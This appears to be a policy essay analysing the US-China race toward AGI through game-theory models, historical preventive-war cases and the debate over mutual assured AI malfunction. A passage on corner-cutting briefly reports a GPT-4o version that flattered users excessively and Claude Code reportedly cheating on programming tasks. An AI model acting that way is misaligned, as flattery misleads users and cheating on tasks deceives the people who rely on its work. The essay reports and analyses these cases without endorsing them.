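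The race models suggest that Beijing's reaction would depend on which gap it noticed. On broad tests China trails by months, and in the models a lead that narrow makes both sides cut corners. The gap is much wider on the hardest cyber tasks, such as the browser attacks that Kimi K3 failed to complete. Chinese officials might find the wider gap discouraging enough to give up on the race, or frightening enough to demand a crash program.

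Beijing also cannot easily check the claims. OpenAI decides for itself when a model is "Critical." Published government tests come closer to the transparency that Kreps assumes, but the American and British governments run them, and both are potential adversaries of China.

### Four kinds of announcement

Whether an announcement is true and what accompanies it probably matter more than the fact that someone made it.

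A true announcement paired with reassurance has the best chance of calming a rival. In November 1921 the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a naval conference in Washington by offering to scrap 30 American capital ships, some of them still under construction. The United States could plainly have outbuilt the other naval powers, so they had reason to take the offer seriously, and the Washington Naval Treaty followed within three months. An equivalent for AI might be a published test result together with a limit on military use that China could verify. The limit has to make the leader give up something it values. Gilpatric's assurance that the United States didn't seek violence gave up nothing, and Moscow had little reason to believe it.

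When a true announcement comes with a threat, as Gilpatric's did over Berlin, it may deter a rival from the specific step it was about to take. The rival also learns that the other side knows its weakness and intends to use it. That gives the rival a reason to look for a quick remedy, especially if it expects the gap to widen.

A false announcement paired with a threat is worse for the country that makes it. Khrushchev's boasts won him no concessions over Berlin and helped bring on an American build-up he couldn't match. Such a bluff works only while nobody can check it, and it gives the other side a strong reason to find a way to check.

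False or exaggerated claims can also come with friendly words. These may do little harm at first, but a rival that discovers the exaggeration will probably trust the friendly words less. If the rival believes the claim instead, it may conclude that it has less time than it really does.

The American declaration of 2026 doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. The US lead is real, but Trump overstates it, and he was warm toward Xi in Shenzhen just after his government tightened the chip rules.

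## Why might both governments race when both would prefer restraint?

Two governments can both prefer a slower, safer race and still speed up, because each fears losing if it slows down alone. Whether they can both slow down depends on how much either would gain by speeding up while the other held back, and on how much harm the resulting haste would do to both.

### A game for two countries

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), reduces the problem to one choice: how fast to move.

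1. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, which takes resources away from reducing risks. Neither knows what the other has chosen.
2. Exactly one country builds AGI. It receives A, and the other receives B.
3. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the country that held back wins with probability x, which is less than one half.
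4. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c. It stands for dangers such as new weapons, loss of control over the AI and war between great powers.

Suppose that A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25. If both countries hold back, each can expect a payoff of 6. A country that accelerates alone wins three times out of four, so it can expect 8, minus the cost c. Before subtracting c, the temptation to accelerate is therefore 2, or in general (0.5 − x)(A − B).

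| A country's choice | Its rival's choice | Its payoff if c = 1 | Its payoff if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerate | Hold back | 7 | 5 |
| Hold back | Accelerate | 3 | 1 |
| Accelerate | Accelerate | 5 | 3 |

When c is 1, each country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does. It gets 7 instead of 6 if the rival holds back, and 5 instead of 3 if the rival accelerates. Both therefore accelerate and get 5, although they could have had 6 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who each do better by betraying the other but would both be better off if both stayed silent. When c is 3, a country does better to hold back as long as its rival does. This is a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable.

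A larger danger doesn't guarantee restraint. A country that expects its rival to accelerate always gains by accelerating too, however large c is, because one reckless country is enough to inflict the full damage on both. Under these payoffs, a country should hold back only if the chance of its rival doing the same is greater than the temptation divided by c. With a temptation of 2, that chance must exceed two-thirds when c is 3, but only one in ten when c is 20. Abraham and colleagues put so much weight on verification because restraint depends on each country's confidence that the other will hold back.

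The dilemma also arises because each country counts only the harm to itself. With c at 1, a country that accelerates alone gains 1 and leaves its rival worse off by 3. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) treats this neglected harm as a separate reason to race, alongside impatience and the contest for the prize.

### How much is winning worth?

The temptation depends heavily on A − B, the difference between coming first and coming second, which nobody knows. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because the winner would still have to find tasks that AGI does more cheaply than the alternatives and turn the results into wealth and power. If that makes second place worth 6 instead of 2, the temptation in the example falls from 2 to 1.

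*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a much harsher assumption, that a country's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Under this assumption, pausing to work on safety makes a country less secure immediately, while the danger from unsafe AI lies in the future, so both countries cut safety work to the minimum. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who find second place unacceptable might tolerate a risk of 10% or more of losing control of AI.

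A declared race can push governments toward the harsher view. If "whoever wins AI wins," as Trump put it, then B is close to zero. The RAND model assumes that the two governments agree about the danger, but they may not, and one government that takes the risk lightly is enough to start a race. Suppose Washington thinks c is 1 and Beijing thinks it is 3. Washington accelerates regardless of what Beijing does, and Beijing accelerates too because it expects this.

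### Why later punishment may not deter cheating

Rivals who deal with each other for years can often cooperate, because a country that cheats today can expect retaliation tomorrow. This works if they care enough about the future and don't know when the game will end. If they know which round is the last, nothing deters cheating in that round. Neither side then has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first.

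AGI is a one-time prize in the RAND model, so a country that cheats and builds it first never faces retaliation. Abraham and colleagues study this by letting the countries choose their pace again in each round, with probability p that AGI does not arrive in that round. Both hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently.

Suppose for simplicity that a country's pace doesn't affect what it earns from ordinary AI before AGI arrives. Cheating improves a country's odds only until its rival responds, so its expected gain is 2 × (1 − p), where 1 − p is the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. It loses the full c, because both countries will now be racing when AGI arrives. If c is 1 and the chance of AGI in each round is 10 percent, a country that cheats gains 0.2 and loses 1, so restraint holds. If the chance is 80 percent, it gains 1.6 and still loses 1, so restraint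 fails. The same payoffs that made restraint impossible in a single round can therefore support it while AGI seems distant, but the threat of punishment weakens as AGI gets closer.

In a long race, punishing a country for speeding up works best if two cautious countries earn more before it ends than two hurried ones. That may not be true of AI, since faster development can bring in customers sooner.

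A round is, in effect, the time a country needs to notice cheating and respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine that delay in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms choose their speed at every moment while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

Fudenberg and Koh wrote about firms, but they think their results might apply to the United States and China. If the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. If it is moderate, the firms can end up either racing or keeping to a safe pace. If it is high, racing regardless of the danger is no longer stable, because a leader gains by slowing down at least briefly. When firms can hide new models for a while before releasing them, restraint at moderate risk remains stable only if the delay is short.

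In the model, only the leader's progress creates danger, so the leader can reduce the danger by itself. In some cases it slows down or pauses, lets the follower catch up, and then the two advance together at a safe speed. In one example, the leader starts at the limit of what is safe. It would keep to the safe speed while the follower catches up if the follower were then willing to slow down too. But if the follower never slows, the leader races from the start, because its payoff is 0.3448, compared with 0.3396 for keeping to the safe speed until the two are level and then racing. For Washington, cooperating this way would mean letting China catch up, which the American declaration of a race promises to prevent.

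### When one country starts ahead

The RAND model treats the United States and China as equals, which they are not. The following extension keeps the model's payoffs but gives one country better starting odds. It uses a formula from *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), in which a country with a lead of Δ wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where σ measures uncertainty about the technology. Racing against a rival that holds back improves a country's position by 0.15.

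With a lead of 0.2 and σ at 0.1, the leader wins 88 percent of the time if both choose the same pace. Accelerating alone raises the leader's chance of winning from 88 to 97 percent, and the follower's from 12 to 38 percent. With A at 10 and B at 2, these gains are worth about 0.7 to the leader and 2.1 to the follower.

If c is 1, the leader would hold back as long as the follower did. But the follower accelerates anyway, and the leader then accelerates to regain the 26 points it has lost. Each side's choice depends on how much accelerating changes its odds, not on who is ahead. Suppose the follower were so short of chips that accelerating could raise its chance only from 12 to 20 percent. Accelerating would then be worth about 0.6 to the follower, which is less than c, and both countries could hold back.

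Laboratory evidence is consistent with this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, and players also took account of their opponent's earlier choices. Volunteers in an experiment are a poor stand-in for a government, but officials may well be similarly tempted to take risks when their country is behind.

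In Roussel and colleagues' own model, the leader has a reason to pause even if the follower races. The danger comes only from the country that wins, and a winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A leader that expects to win would therefore create most of the danger itself by racing. By their formulas, assuming the lead used above and a winner that takes everything, the leader pauses even if the follower races when a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. The follower still races in that range, even if the leader pauses, a case they call "Subversion." If a catastrophe is worse than that, both pause.

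Unlike Roussel and colleagues, Abraham and colleagues assume that a second hurried program adds no danger, and they list this assumption as a limitation. Two rushed programs are probably more dangerous than one, so their model may make retaliation look more attractive than it is. But Roussel and colleagues' paper is an unreviewed preprint, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

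### Richardson's equations

Governments might also race without working out any payoffs, simply by reacting to each other. The British mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson, a pacifist who also pioneered mathematical weather forecasting, described arms races with two equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' levels of armament, so x no longer means a probability. k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, while a and b measure how strongly the burden of its own arms holds it back. g and h stand for grievances or ambitions that would make a country arm even if its rival had no arms. The race settles down if ab is greater than kl and grows without limit if kl is greater.

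Suppose a and b are both 1, k is 0.3 and l is 1.5. The second country reacts strongly, but the race still settles because the product kl is 0.45, which is less than ab. If g and h are both 1, the two countries level off at about 2.4 and 4.5. A government that reacts weakly can therefore keep the race stable even when the other reacts strongly.

But the outcome depends heavily on how calm it stays. If k rises to 0.6, the same two countries don't stop until they reach 16 and 25, and if it rises to 0.7, they never stop. A relationship near that threshold is fragile because a small change in how calm one government stays has a very large effect on how far both countries go.

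An AI race may be closer to the threshold than the battleship race was, because AI earns money, which weakens the brake on building more. If the brake terms a and b fall from 1 to 0.6, their product falls to 0.36, below 0.45, and the original race runs away even though neither country has become more nervous. Nobody has reliable values for the United States and China, and real governments sometimes stop to think, while the ones in Richardson's model never do. The equations are therefore most useful for showing which changes would make a race harder to stop.

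### Slowing the rival instead

A government can also get ahead by holding its rival back. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, models the United States and China as choosing whether to cooperate or sabotage each other. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but when the game is played only once, the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

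Root then adds three complications, each of which makes the competition worse: AGI breakthroughs that produce "wonder weapons," repeated rounds, and the possibility of preemptive strikes. Repeated rounds make it worse even though repetition is the usual textbook solution to a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root includes risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous AI to others, and AI systems pursuing goals their makers didn't intend. Even then, he mainly has in mind cooperation to keep the technology from spreading.

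Mutual sabotage follows from the payoffs Root chose, so it isn't a forecast. But it suggests that an agreement that limits only the speed of AI development might be too narrow. Two countries could promise to develop it slowly and still have reason to damage each other's projects.

### Do competitors really cut corners?

The best evidence that governments might race even when both would prefer restraint is in Miles Brundage's chapter in Kreps and colleagues, though it concerns companies. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stated in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. This is close to the strategy in the RAND model, where a country accelerates if it expects its rival to.

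Brundage accepts that safety tests have become shorter in recent years partly because companies have become better at testing. But if that were the only reason, companies would be catching more problems before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively, and users of Anthropic's Claude Code reported that it cheated on programming tasks.

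Security at leading AI companies is also weak. RAND specialists found that these companies were years away from reliably keeping out skilled government hackers, though some expected to have extremely capable systems sooner. Hackers reportedly broke into OpenAI in 2023. If an American company neglects security to stay ahead of China, China might steal its best model.

This evidence supports the general claim that competition weakens safety. But these companies compete mainly with one another, so the evidence does not show that rivalry with China caused the corner-cutting, or how much the race between the two governments weakens safety further.

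The calls to slow down in September 2026 also look like what people in such a dilemma would say. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's proposal, and more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for a slowdown. The executives were mostly asking for a rule that would bind everyone, since a company that slowed down alone could lose its customers. Critics suspected the simpler motive of wanting regulation to protect the biggest companies from new competitors, though the executives could have had both motives.

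### Are governments the real players?

Treating each country as a single player is a serious simplification. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide the pace of development, but American companies mostly set their own pace and would probably keep racing one another even if China stopped.

So a deal between the two governments is not enough unless each can also control its own companies. Washington could in principle restrain American companies more easily than it could secure restraint from China, because it can pass laws that bind every American developer and punish those that cheat. But Trump has cited China as the reason not to pass such laws.

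Roussel and colleagues point out that an American governing party is also competing at home to stay in power, on a four-year presidential cycle. A president who slows AI down may face complaints about lost growth before the next election, and preventing a disaster wins few votes. But electoral pressure could favor restraint if voters became frightened enough of AI.

### The advantages of coming second

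A country that lets its rival go first can sometimes do better, because it can copy what worked, avoid what failed and spend its money on using the technology. Abraham and colleagues leave this possibility out of their main model but acknowledge that it could change the result. If B rises to 9 while A stays at 10, the temptation shrinks from 2 to 0.25, and even a modest shared danger is enough to make mutual restraint stable. If B is larger than A, neither country wants to accelerate.

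China's record so far suggests that following the United States can work well. Chinese companies have stayed within months of the best American models with far less compute, partly because they can learn from published research and perhaps from the outputs of American models. If China does put adoption ahead of building the most advanced models, it also loses less by building them second.

However, following works only while the leader's methods leak out and its lead doesn't help it advance faster. An American company that used its best model to speed up its own research, and kept that model private, might leave a follower with little to copy. American officials could also conclude from the same record that leading isn't worth the effort unless they make copying harder. The advantage of moving second might then persuade Beijing to wait while giving Washington a reason to restrict China further.

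## Would either side use force to keep a lead or to end one?

A deliberate war over AI is unlikely, mainly because the United States and China can each retaliate with nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks and covert sabotage are more plausible, since they cost less and the attacker can deny them. Any of these would become more likely if leaders on either side decided that AGI was close and would permanently settle the balance of power.

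### Why a weakening state might attack

War destroys wealth and lives that both sides could have kept by agreeing on the outcome beforehand. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why governments that understand this still fight. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose lives and wealth worth 20 by fighting. Each can then expect 30 from war (half of 100, minus 20), so both would do better with any division that gives each more than 30.

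Fearon gave two main reasons why states fail to reach such bargains. Leaders may bluff about their strength or resolve, as Khrushchev did about his missiles, so the two sides disagree about how a war would turn out. Or the bargain may depend on a promise that one side will later have no reason to keep, such as a promise not to exploit its future strength. This is called the commitment problem. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell traced several kinds of war to it and emphasized the danger of large, rapid shifts in power.

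To see how this can produce a preventive war, suppose two states divide a prize worth 1 every year, and the winner of a war gets all of it from then on. Each state values next year's income at 90 percent of this year's, so the whole prize forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. One state is declining, with a 50 percent chance of winning a war this year but only 40 percent from next year on. A war would cost it 2.

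1. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3.
2. If it fights next year, it can expect 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2. Next year, then, its rival will offer it a deal worth 2 and no more.
3. The best peace its rival can offer today is the whole of this year's prize followed by that deal, which is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8.

The declining state attacks because war is worth 3 to it and peace only 2.8. A slightly better deal would have prevented the war. If the rival could bind itself to a deal worth 2.3 to the declining state next year, peace would be worth about 3.1 to the declining state. The rival would still keep about 6.9, compared with 3 from a war in which both states lost the same amount. But both states know that once the rival is stronger, it will have no reason to give more than 2.

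The result depends heavily on how much war would reduce the declining state's payoff. If the reduction is 5, fighting now is worth nothing, while peace can be worth at least 1, because the state could take this year's prize even if it got nothing afterward. The two options are worth the same when the reduction is 4.

The speed of the decline also matters. Suppose war costs 2 again, but the declining state's chance of winning falls to 45 percent next year and reaches 40 percent only the year after. In that case, peace is worth up to 3.25 to the state, so it doesn't attack. A slow decline gives the two sides time to keep adjusting their bargain.

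Either country could be the declining one in an AI race. If the United States were about to build AGI, China might see its position getting worse. If the United States already had AGI and China were about to match it, Washington would have an advantage to lose. As Fearon pointed out, the declining state may fear the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack. Chinese leaders might worry, for example, that a much stronger United States could dictate terms over Taiwan without fighting.

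The idea that a peaceful rise can justify war is old. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper the Pentagon has released, notes that a balance of power usually discourages war because outsiders help the likely loser. But it adds that the same logic may call for preventive war against a state growing too large by natural processes.

The example leaves out sabotage, which probably matters more than war in an AI race. A war in the example settles the dispute forever, while wrecking a data center may only delay a rival by some months. That makes sabotage less valuable than war, but the attacker could also lose far less.

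### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and its leaders knew the monopoly wouldn't last. If the theory of preventive war is right, this should have been a dangerous period.

Some Americans did want to use force. In January 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime atomic bomb project, wrote that if the United States were truly realistic, it would destroy an unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. Public talk of preventive war was loudest after the first Soviet test in August 1949. A year later Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech that Americans should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the State Department disowned the remark. Within days, the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its Air War College,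 who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to.

In 1953, President Eisenhower privately asked his secretary of state whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the most favorable moment. Within two years, his government's formal security policy had rejected preventive war.

The United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its atomic monopoly partly because the monopoly was less useful than it sounds. It had only about 50 atomic bombs in mid-1948. In May 1949, a military committee under General Hubert Harmon concluded that the planned atomic attack on 70 cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent but would not force a surrender. The Soviet army could still have overrun much of Western Europe.

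The US government also expected its nuclear monopoly to last longer. In July 1949 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviets tested one the next month. A government planning to attack at the last safe moment would need a more accurate estimate than that.

NSC-68, the main American strategy paper of 1950, rejected preventive war partly on moral grounds, because a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans.

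### The plans to stop China's bomb

China was a much easier target in the early 1960s than it is now. It had no nuclear weapons, couldn't reach the United States with bombers or missiles, and had quarreled with its Soviet ally. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson used declassified files to reconstruct the American debate over whether to use force against China's nuclear program.

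President Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be a grave danger. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the defense secretary a list of possible measures, from diplomatic pressure and sabotage to a blockade, conventional bombing and a tactical nuclear weapon. That July, Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his envoy in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese program or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. In September Kennedy asked Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, whether aircraft could deliver several hundred commandos to a Chinese nuclear site.

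The planning continued under President Johnson. But on September 15, 1964, his senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack the country without provocation. They left open the possibility of striking if fighting with China began for some other reason. China tested its first bomb a month later.

That April, Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, had made the best case against an attack. He thought a small Chinese arsenal would change little, because the United States would remain vastly stronger and Chinese leaders would know it. In terms of the example above, China's bomb would barely have lowered America's odds. He also expected China to rebuild within several years of any attack.

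American intelligence was too poor for a reliable strike. Analysts expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium and suspected that a plant at Baotou was producing it. The bomb instead used enriched uranium from Lanzhou, so destroying the Baotou plant probably wouldn't have prevented the test.

States have attacked other nuclear programs when they had less to fear from the target.

| Program | Possible attacker | What the target could do in return | Outcome |
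|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | United States | Overrun much of Western Europe | No attack |
| China, 1963–64 | United States | Widen the fighting in Asia | Plans, but no attack |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel | Very little | Israel bombed a reactor |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel | Fire conventional missiles | Israel bombed a reactor |
| Iran, 2025 | Israel and the United States | Fire conventional missiles | Both bombed nuclear sites |

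The Soviet Union also held back from attacking China's nuclear sites in 1969, when China already had a few bombs. During a border conflict that year, a Soviet diplomat had asked an American official how Washington would react to such an attack. The pattern fits the model, though a handful of cases can't prove a rule.

The Chinese case also shows how badly leaders considering a preventive attack can misjudge the future. An attack in 1964 would have hit a future partner of the United States. President Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years after China's nuclear test, and the two countries began to cooperate against the Soviet Union.

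### When AGI would make an attack tempting

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, applied this theory to AGI for RAND. Their later version, as Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes it, gives four variables:

1. The kind of shift in power that leaders expect.
2. How well the available means of preventing it would work.
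3. How much those means would cost.
4. Whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as a war or as extreme demands once the rival is stronger.

The worked example above includes the size of the shift and the cost of war, but it assumes that war settles the matter and that a stronger rival will exploit its strength. Either assumption could be wrong for AI, so the second and fourth variables could change the answer. For instance, a Chinese government that expected to steal an American model soon after it was finished would have little reason to bomb the data center training it.

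Burdette and Demelash worked through three scenarios and concluded that war is unlikely. But they judged a state more likely to fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the later version of their work, reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks.

This makes sense in the bargaining model. A state trying to stop a rival's AGI has to act on a guess about a technology nobody has built, and it is probably the weaker side. A state that already has AGI knows more about what it can do, and may believe it would now lose less by attacking. In the example, this would be like its cost of war falling from 5 to 2.

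If either side used force, it would more likely be the United States while it leads, although most American discussion is about what China might do. But the United States let its nuclear monopoly end in 1949 without using force to keep it, which is a reason to doubt that it would attack to preserve a lead in AI. A monopoly on AGI might also be very short. If China stayed six to eight months behind, Washington would have only that long to decide whether its lead was worth fighting to extend.

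The study applies a framework to imagined situations, so its probabilities are judgments rather than measurements. This limits how strongly the result can support a conclusion.

### What leaders believe

According to Burdette and Demelash, an attack is more likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and most likely when they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's advantage to last. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes from this that telling officials how powerful AI might become could make them more willing to attack, though withholding this from them seems absurd.

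A declared race spreads these beliefs. The slogan "Whoever wins AI wins" is useful to a president who wants faster construction permits, but it would also give a Chinese general who took it literally an argument for sabotage.

In his chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller also thinks the speed of AI progress matters less to deterrence than what decision-makers expect. Advocates of AGI have suggested that it might provide irresistible offensive weapons, invulnerable defenses, explosive economic growth or the ability to manipulate an enemy's politics. Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s and thinks countries would then need more than a few years to use it widely.

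He also notes that fear alone isn't enough to cause a war, because leaders would still have to decide that force was a good response. Chinese leaders might decide against it if they expected to benefit from coming second, since damaging the American programs would leave them less to copy. They might also doubt that Washington could control a private company's AGI.

Neither side currently seems to expect the sudden defeat that would justify a preventive attack. Michael Mazarr of RAND observes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that American officials and AI executives assume they can stay ahead, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition. A dramatic breakthrough could change either side's mind.

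### Three ways to discourage an attack

Mueller groups the ways of averting preventive attacks into three strategies:

| Strategy | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Protect and preempt | Make an attack likely to fail by hiding, hardening, duplicating or defending AI facilities | Much of the cost comes up front, and the attacker can choose whatever remains weak |
| Threaten and respond | Make an attack too costly through retaliation | The threat must be believable, and the victim must know who attacked |
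| Reassure and reward | Make peace more attractive through openness, shared technology or other benefits | Reputations change slowly, and either side can withdraw the benefits |

Protecting a data center may not deter intrusions that cost almost nothing, because a hostile government might attempt them hundreds of times even if each one is very unlikely to succeed. Protection can also turn into aggression, because one way to protect a data center is to destroy whatever might attack it.

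Retaliation in kind may not deter the side that is behind in an unequal race. If China damaged an American AI project and the United States damaged a far less advanced Chinese one in return, Beijing might be satisfied with the exchange. Mueller compares this to trading a rook for an opponent's queen in chess. Washington would therefore have to threaten something more valuable than Chinese AI, but Beijing might not believe a threat of heavy punishment for a small act of sabotage.

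Secrecy makes retaliation even harder, because the United States might never be sure who had corrupted a model's training data, whereas it would know who had launched a wave of missiles. The attacks that are easiest to deny probably do less damage, which partly offsets this problem.

According to Mueller, reassurance works best when the benefits are continuing and depend on good behavior. In the bargaining example, the rising state's promise fails because nothing would force it to keep that promise later. Giving China access to some American AI services every month would not remove the commitment problem, since Washington could end the access. But Beijing would lose a current benefit if it attacked.

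The three strategies partly conflict. To reassure its rival, a country would have to leave its data centers exposed, so it can't also make them as safe as possible, and sharing technology may help the rival attack. Mueller thinks better tools for tracing covert attacks would be worth having under any strategy. Many forms of backup capacity threaten nobody, although they cost money.

### The Stokes proposal

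In September 2026, news reports described a call for the United States to prepare for strikes on Chinese data centers. The source is *Superpowers and AGI*, which the think tank CNAS published on August 27. Jacob Stokes, who wrote it, worked on national security in the Obama White House.

Stokes's formal recommendation, which is milder than the headlines, is that officials hold a planning exercise on when and how Washington might act against a Chinese AGI program. He wanted them to examine diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military force. The strikes are part of a scenario in which a surprise breakthrough brings China to AGI first or close to it, and they include preventive attacks before China finishes. Agencies would have to work out which facilities to hit and with what weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war. He also recommended preparing to steal Chinese AGI technology and opening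 diplomatic channels with Beijing on AI.

Planning strikes doesn't mean wanting to carry them out, and the Joint Chiefs' 1963 list led to no attack. An exercise might persuade officials that strikes would fail. But Chinese planners will also read the proposal, and they can't know how seriously Washington takes it. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called such strikes the height of recklessness because they would punish a possible future use of the technology.

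The CNAS report itself gives some reasons for caution. Stokes divides the race into periods: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp, one has it, and both have it. He concedes that these periods may blur together if AGI does not arrive at a distinct, visible moment. In that case, a president might never get a clear warning that it was time to strike. Stokes also doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance, which weakens the case for risking a nuclear war to stop it.

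In March 2026 Iran reportedly bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. This suggests that a state at war may treat commercial data centers as military targets. It is weak evidence about whether a state at peace would start a war to stop AGI, or would strike the territory of a nuclear power, since Iran was already at war and hit buildings in neighboring countries without nuclear weapons.

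Mueller warns that a war over Taiwan could also lead either side to strike the other's AI industry, to apply pressure or to weaken it economically, even though AI had not caused the war. The American decision of 1964 similarly ruled out an unprovoked attack but left room for an attack during another conflict. Missiles may therefore be most likely to hit American or Chinese data centers during a war that began over something other than AI.

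### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some writers hope that the threat of sabotage could prevent a dangerous race. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear rivals can each destroy the other.

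One argument is that any country's bid for superintelligence threatens every other country, because it may lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate the rest. On this argument, rivals will sabotage the project, first through spying and covert interference, then through open cyberattacks and, if necessary, physical attacks on data centers. The threat of sabotage should therefore deter every country from making the bid.

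In an interview with Lawfare, Hendrycks argued against a crash program like the Manhattan Project because the United States could not assume it would have a substantial lead.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy distinguishes MAIM as a prediction from MAIM as a recommendation. Someone could think China will sabotage an American bid for superintelligence and still wish it wouldn't. As a prediction, MAIM depends on whether rivals can see a bid for dominance and stop it without starting an uncontrollable war.

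Large data centers are hard to hide, and American AI companies are not secure against skilled government hackers. Delaney expects China to be able to follow technical progress inside American projects. Mazarr objects that such intelligence would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war, because superintelligence would probably emerge through many small steps. For example, an American company could add computing power gradually without crossing an obvious threshold.

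In a review that draws on Hendrycks and Adam Khoja's reply to critics of MAIM, Delaney counters that vague limits can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its jets, and that uncertainty makes it more careful. Minor sabotage could also reveal a country's limits before anything worse happened.

That answers the complaint about unclear limits well, but the complaint about intelligence gathering less well. No instrument can show how close a model is to improving itself without human help, the way radar can show where a jet is. China might misjudge what an American breakthrough meant even if it had stolen all the technical documents. Delaney adds that many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of language model can lead to superintelligence, so Beijing might notice too late.

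An attack might not stop a rival's AI development. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) criticized MAIM, and Mazarr has since restated the case. He argues that neither the US nor China can hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A country might also move its computers underground or spread training across many sites. If it reached superintelligence before being attacked, it might be able to block the attack.

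The reply is that attackers would need to hit only some targets, because computing power is concentrated in relatively few places. Protecting it would take years and a great deal of money, and China could catch up in the meantime. China could also tamper with an American model, or merely claim to have done so, and American commanders might then refuse to trust the model with anything important.

This reply is convincing only if the goal is to delay a project rather than prevent it. Sabotage could plausibly set a project back by months, and Delaney counts an attack campaign as effective if it delays American AI development by six months. Stopping a rich and determined country for years would require repeated attacks, each with some risk of discovery.

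**Would the conflict stay limited?** Rehman and colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each government would watch the other's progress with near paranoia. An ordinary equipment failure might look like sabotage. Cyberattacks are already common, but an open attack on a data center on American soil would break with decades of restraint between nuclear powers.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose limiting this danger by having governments explain in advance how they would escalate, and by putting data centers far from cities. Delaney thinks an alarmed China would probably start with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, leaving time to negotiate. He thinks China might also agree to limit its own AI development, in which case the United States could do the same without conceding the race.

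Much then depends on how Washington would interpret the attacks. Delaney acknowledges that Washington might think China was bluffing, or that giving in might look weak. A president who had promised to win the race would find it especially hard to justify slowing down because of a Chinese cyberattack.

### How likely is it to work?

Delaney gives rough probabilities for a slightly different chain of events. He gives about a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States had a monopoly on superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would use attacks to delay American development by at least six months, and if it did so, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 percent chance of the whole chain.

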